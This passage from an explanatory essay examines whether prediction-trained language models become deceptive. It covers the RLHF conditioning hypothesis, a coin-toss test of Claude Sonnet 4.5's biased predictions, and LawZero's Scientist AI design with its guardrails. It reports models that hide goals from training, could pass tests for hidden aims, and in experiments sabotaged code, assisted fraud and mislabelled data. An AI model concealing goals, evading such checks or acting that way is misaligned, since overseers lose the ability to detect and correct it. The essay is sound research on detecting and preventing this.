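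Hubinger replied that awareness does help in pre-training, but less than in almost any kind of reinforcement learning. It can help a model predict how people curate data, what AI laboratories will do and what other AI systems write. Even under the original argument, awareness eventually becomes useful enough for gradient descent to develop it, so the argument supports only a delay. That delay matters if the prediction goal is firmly in place before the model understands its situation.

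A model might be able to tell that it is in training without relying on the text it reads. Developers have often trained networks with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and they sometimes add a different kind of noise when the network is in use. The research organisation LawZero has discussed whether a model could use such differences to tell that it is in training.

Deception also requires an aim that lasts until the trainers can no longer change the model. Log loss rewards preparing for later words in the same text, as pre-caching shows, but it doesn't reward preparing for anything beyond that text. A long-term aim would have to come from elsewhere, such as the mechanisms the model uses to predict people's plans.

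*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a forum post by the user porby, gives another reason for optimism. Prediction loss is dense, because every token tests all the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. A text of a thousand tokens gives the model a thousand corrections, whereas an agent rewarded for finishing a long task may receive a single number, which it can earn in many ways. Training would therefore quickly correct any goal that distorted a predictor's outputs.

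This works well against a goal that affects the model's predictions during training, but a competent schemer would predict as well as an honest model. Porby answers that earlier, less capable versions of the model would not yet know how to conceal the goal, so gradient descent would have many chances to remove it. If the goal appeared suddenly, the model would need to be able to protect it from the start. Porby thinks training is very unlikely to produce such a goal but doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

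Another post by porby, *One path to coherence*, considers a predictor that is almost right. Suppose its outputs suggest that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could become more consistent without choosing a goal in the world, by treating each choice as correct in its own context, as an ideal predictor does when it predicts people with opposite goals. A model trained on prediction already has an enormous number of such conditional rules, so adding one more is simpler than replacing them all with a goal. Outside competition could still push it toward a goal, since systems that protect their resources tend to outlast systems that don't.

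Both arguments are weakest where a prediction affects what it predicts. Fixed training text can't contain the right answer to a question about the model's own next answer, so training doesn't determine which self-consistent answer the model gives. Porby proposes testing for hidden aims by having a model rewrite the second half of many texts, then scoring the originals and the rewrites against possible goals. If the rewrites consistently scored higher on one goal, the model might be pursuing it. The test can find only goals that researchers think to include, and a model that recognised the test could pass it despite having a hidden aim.

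### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

The argument so far concerns pre-training, but hardly anyone uses a model that has only been pre-trained. Hubinger and colleagues considered the possibility that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leaves the model a predictor and changes only what it predicts. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it is true, training a model to be helpful has much the same effect as a prompt that says a helpful person wrote the reply.

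The mathematics makes this plausible for one common kind of training. Trainers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the pre-trained model's probabilities. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives reply x the probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p is the pre-trained probability and r the reward. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the likelihood of some evidence in place of the exponential. Suppose a pre-trained model gives a helpful reply a probability of 0.2, an evasive one 0.5 and a rude one 0.3, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the new probabilities are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. With β at 0.1, the helpful reply has a probability above 0.999.

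The formula describes only the outputs of an ideal result. A predictor of helpful people and an agent that seeks reward could both produce these probabilities, which Hubinger and colleagues see as the main problem. A developer can choose a safer condition for a predictor, but changing the condition won't change a deceptive agent's goal.

They describe how training could produce a model that is no longer a predictor, whether path dependence is high or low. With high path dependence, the model at first predicts a helpful agent in full. Gradient descent then removes most of that agent and keeps only the part that optimises, which now chooses the model's own actions. With low path dependence, training may favour a short goal from which the model can work out how to earn reward, because that goal may take less space than a long description of the right kind of helpful agent. A prompt supplies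 such a description as text, but a fine-tuned model has to store it in its parameters.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis more likely to hold with high path dependence, because training then starts from a real predictor, and where it starts affects the model it produces. Mixing in more pre-training, or penalising changes to the original probabilities, should also make the model keep its general ability to predict, though it might not use that ability to choose its replies.

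### Evidence from base and fine-tuned models

The conditioning hypothesis would predict some surprising experimental results. When researchers trained a language model to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for, it also began to express a wish to harm people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this as an inference about character, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer made the model malicious, because the code was evidence of following instructions.

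Marks and colleagues also describe a test that a pure predictor should pass. A user writes that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the model gets, and the message breaks off just before the result. The model is to solve a simple probability problem if the coin lands heads and plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it gave substantially more probability to the result that led to its preferred task. The base model, which had only been pre-trained, typically gave each result about 50 per cent.

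The true probability is known here, which allows a comparison that the rhyme experiments lacked. On a fair coin, splitting the probability 88 to 1 gives an expected loss of 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for a 50-50 forecast. Post-training had apparently shifted the prediction towards what the assistant prefers, even in text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing. The base model's result is reassuring, but a coin toss with no consequences is a weak test for deception, because a deceptive agent would have no reason to reveal itself there.

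Marks and colleagues conclude that treating fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a document with instructions for making anthrax. Some features in post-trained models have no counterpart before post-training, although one study put their share below 1 per cent. But outside conversations, post-trained models mostly continue text much as base models do. They seem better described as modified predictors than as pure predictors or wholly new agents.

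It is unclear whether the modification has aims of its own. In what Marks and colleagues call the operating-system view, the network only simulates the assistant, and any goals belong to that character. The assistant's preferences might then simply have affected the coin toss. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and uses the assistant as a mask. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* links this view to deceptive alignment.

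A possibility between these two views is that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose trainers want a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it learns to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies. Examining the characters' intentions would miss this deception. The switch could be a learned rule that involves no planning, like the routers in Mixture-of-Depths.

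The great expansion of reinforcement learning in 2025 is a harder test for the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less accurate that year, but this was an impression and they did not measure it. They expect that much more post-training could create goals outside any character. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data.

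Such behaviour doesn't have to come from a hidden long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to reinforcement learning that rewards the wrong thing when results are hard to check. It describes this misbehaviour as driven by something like drives and heuristics, which training the model's character has not removed. This suggests that RLHF could produce a model with many local habits that earn reward, as a third possibility besides a predictor under a new condition and a deceptive agent. These habits could do serious harm without any plan to gain power.

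Hubinger has drawn a similar distinction between the stages of training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 post, he lowered his estimate of the chance that pre-training alone would create a coherent misaligned model from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. He was more concerned about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, which he had given a 20–25 per cent chance of being catastrophic. The evidence from base models gives the 2023 argument some support, but it provides little information about the models that most people use.

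### Scientist AI

If the danger comes from post-training, one response is to build a predictor and never train it to act. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing such a design, called Scientist AI. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training an assistant to please people teaches it to choose outputs for their consequences, which can give it goals nobody intended. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act). The design keeps the intelligence and limits the other two.

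*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) first proposes changing the training data. Ordinary pre-training teaches a model to continue human text, which may express people's wish to survive or gain power. The proposed system would convert a sentence such as "compound C is safe" into a record that a particular author made this claim at a particular time. It would reserve plain factual statements for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. Whether the compound is safe then becomes a hidden variable that helps explain who claimed what, and the predictor must give it a probability.

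A user of Scientist AI could ask whether the diamond is still in the vault, whereas a user of the 2023 approach can only ask what a camera would show. The answer is useful only if the predictor attaches the intended meaning to a statement that nobody has checked. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a wrong meaning would fail to explain many sources at once, but they treat this as an assumption to test.

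Their second measure is consequence-invariant training, in which training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. It uses a fixed dataset and excludes reinforcement learning based on later events. Developers also may not choose between versions by their accuracy after release, since that could reward a version for making the world easier to predict. They may still add later events to the dataset for a future training run.

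Bengio and colleagues make the idea precise by considering changes to the future that keep its probabilities the same, such as swapping left and right. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers change only as the swap requires. For example, suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the forecast. A forecaster steering it to 5 would predict "up" at both 4 and −4. An invariant forecaster can't do this, because if it is biased toward "up" at 4, it must be equally biased toward "down" at −4. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the world having enough symmetries of the right kind.

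When several forecasts would each come true, software outside the predictor chooses among them by rules that people can inspect. In the example of the bank run, it could choose the forecast of 0.1 instead of 0.9 because fewer people would be harmed. A guardrail also withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm H too much:

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

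Here Q is the predictor's probability, logit p is log(p/(1 − p)), and α is a threshold. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, a logit difference of 0.69. It would release one that raised the chance from 10 to 12 per cent, a logit difference of 0.20, although this adds twenty times as much risk. A second threshold limits the combined risk from all the answers.

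The guardrail depends on honest estimates, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They group predictors by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate risk many times, in a coordinated way, to cause serious harm. They expect C to be modest because training provides no signal towards such predictors.

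The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on how large the two numbers are. Hardly any untrained network predicts well, so nobody can measure R for low losses by sampling random networks. Training also creates structures that random networks lack. If accurate prediction required internal planners, and planners made coordinated errors more likely, C could be large even though training never rewarded a consequence. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would still have to sustain a pattern of wrong answers about risk, and that training must include questions about risk. They acknowledge that an optimiser working through internal states it can't put into words remains a concern.

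Scientist AI doesn't have enough computation to consider every hidden variable, so a component called the Explainer proposes a few statements that bear on a question, and the predictor estimates whether each is true. A learned rule could select these statements without comparing their expected benefits. As in RLP, the model reasons in words before it predicts, but Scientist AI's predictor also gives each statement a probability, so an argument that doesn't support its conclusion should increase the loss. Part of the decision about what to think about is therefore visible, but the network's allocation of its layers and attention is still hidden.

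The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. For example, when an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks would still control what the agent could do. The design is also largely untested. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting the data but no finished method, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components at scale.

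### What interpretability can check

Hubinger and colleagues hoped that interpretability tools would find the precursors of deception, such as situational awareness and long-term goals, before a model became deceptive. They also wanted tools that could distinguish a physical camera from a general inductor. If deception is unlikely by default, inspecting models for these properties might be enough. Training directly against what the tools find would be harder, because the tools would have to keep working while the model adapted to them.

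Researchers can now find some of the precursors. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic uses probes to monitor its models before release for traits such as deception and awareness of being evaluated. In GPT-4o, other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after the model was trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how badly the model behaved. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so researchers can study it in passages where they already know what it should represent.

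These tools work best for traits that people also have. Marks and colleagues caution that the features a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it develops later, which would make models look more familiar than they are. An objective for allocating layers and attention has no obvious counterpart in human character, so probes for deceit or ambition might not detect it.

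It is also hard to know when a tool has succeeded. Researchers often test their tools on models with a known quirk they have planted. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study that planted quirks in 54 small models using seven kinds of training. The results depended so strongly on the kind of training that the study questions whether current models of this sort are a valid test.

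The Sokoban network remains the best example of reading an objective from a network's internals, but it was an easy case because its internal grids match a small board whose rules the researchers knew. To check a language model the same way, researchers would first have to find a planner in it, then work out whether the planner scores its options by expected accuracy and which camera it uses to define accuracy.
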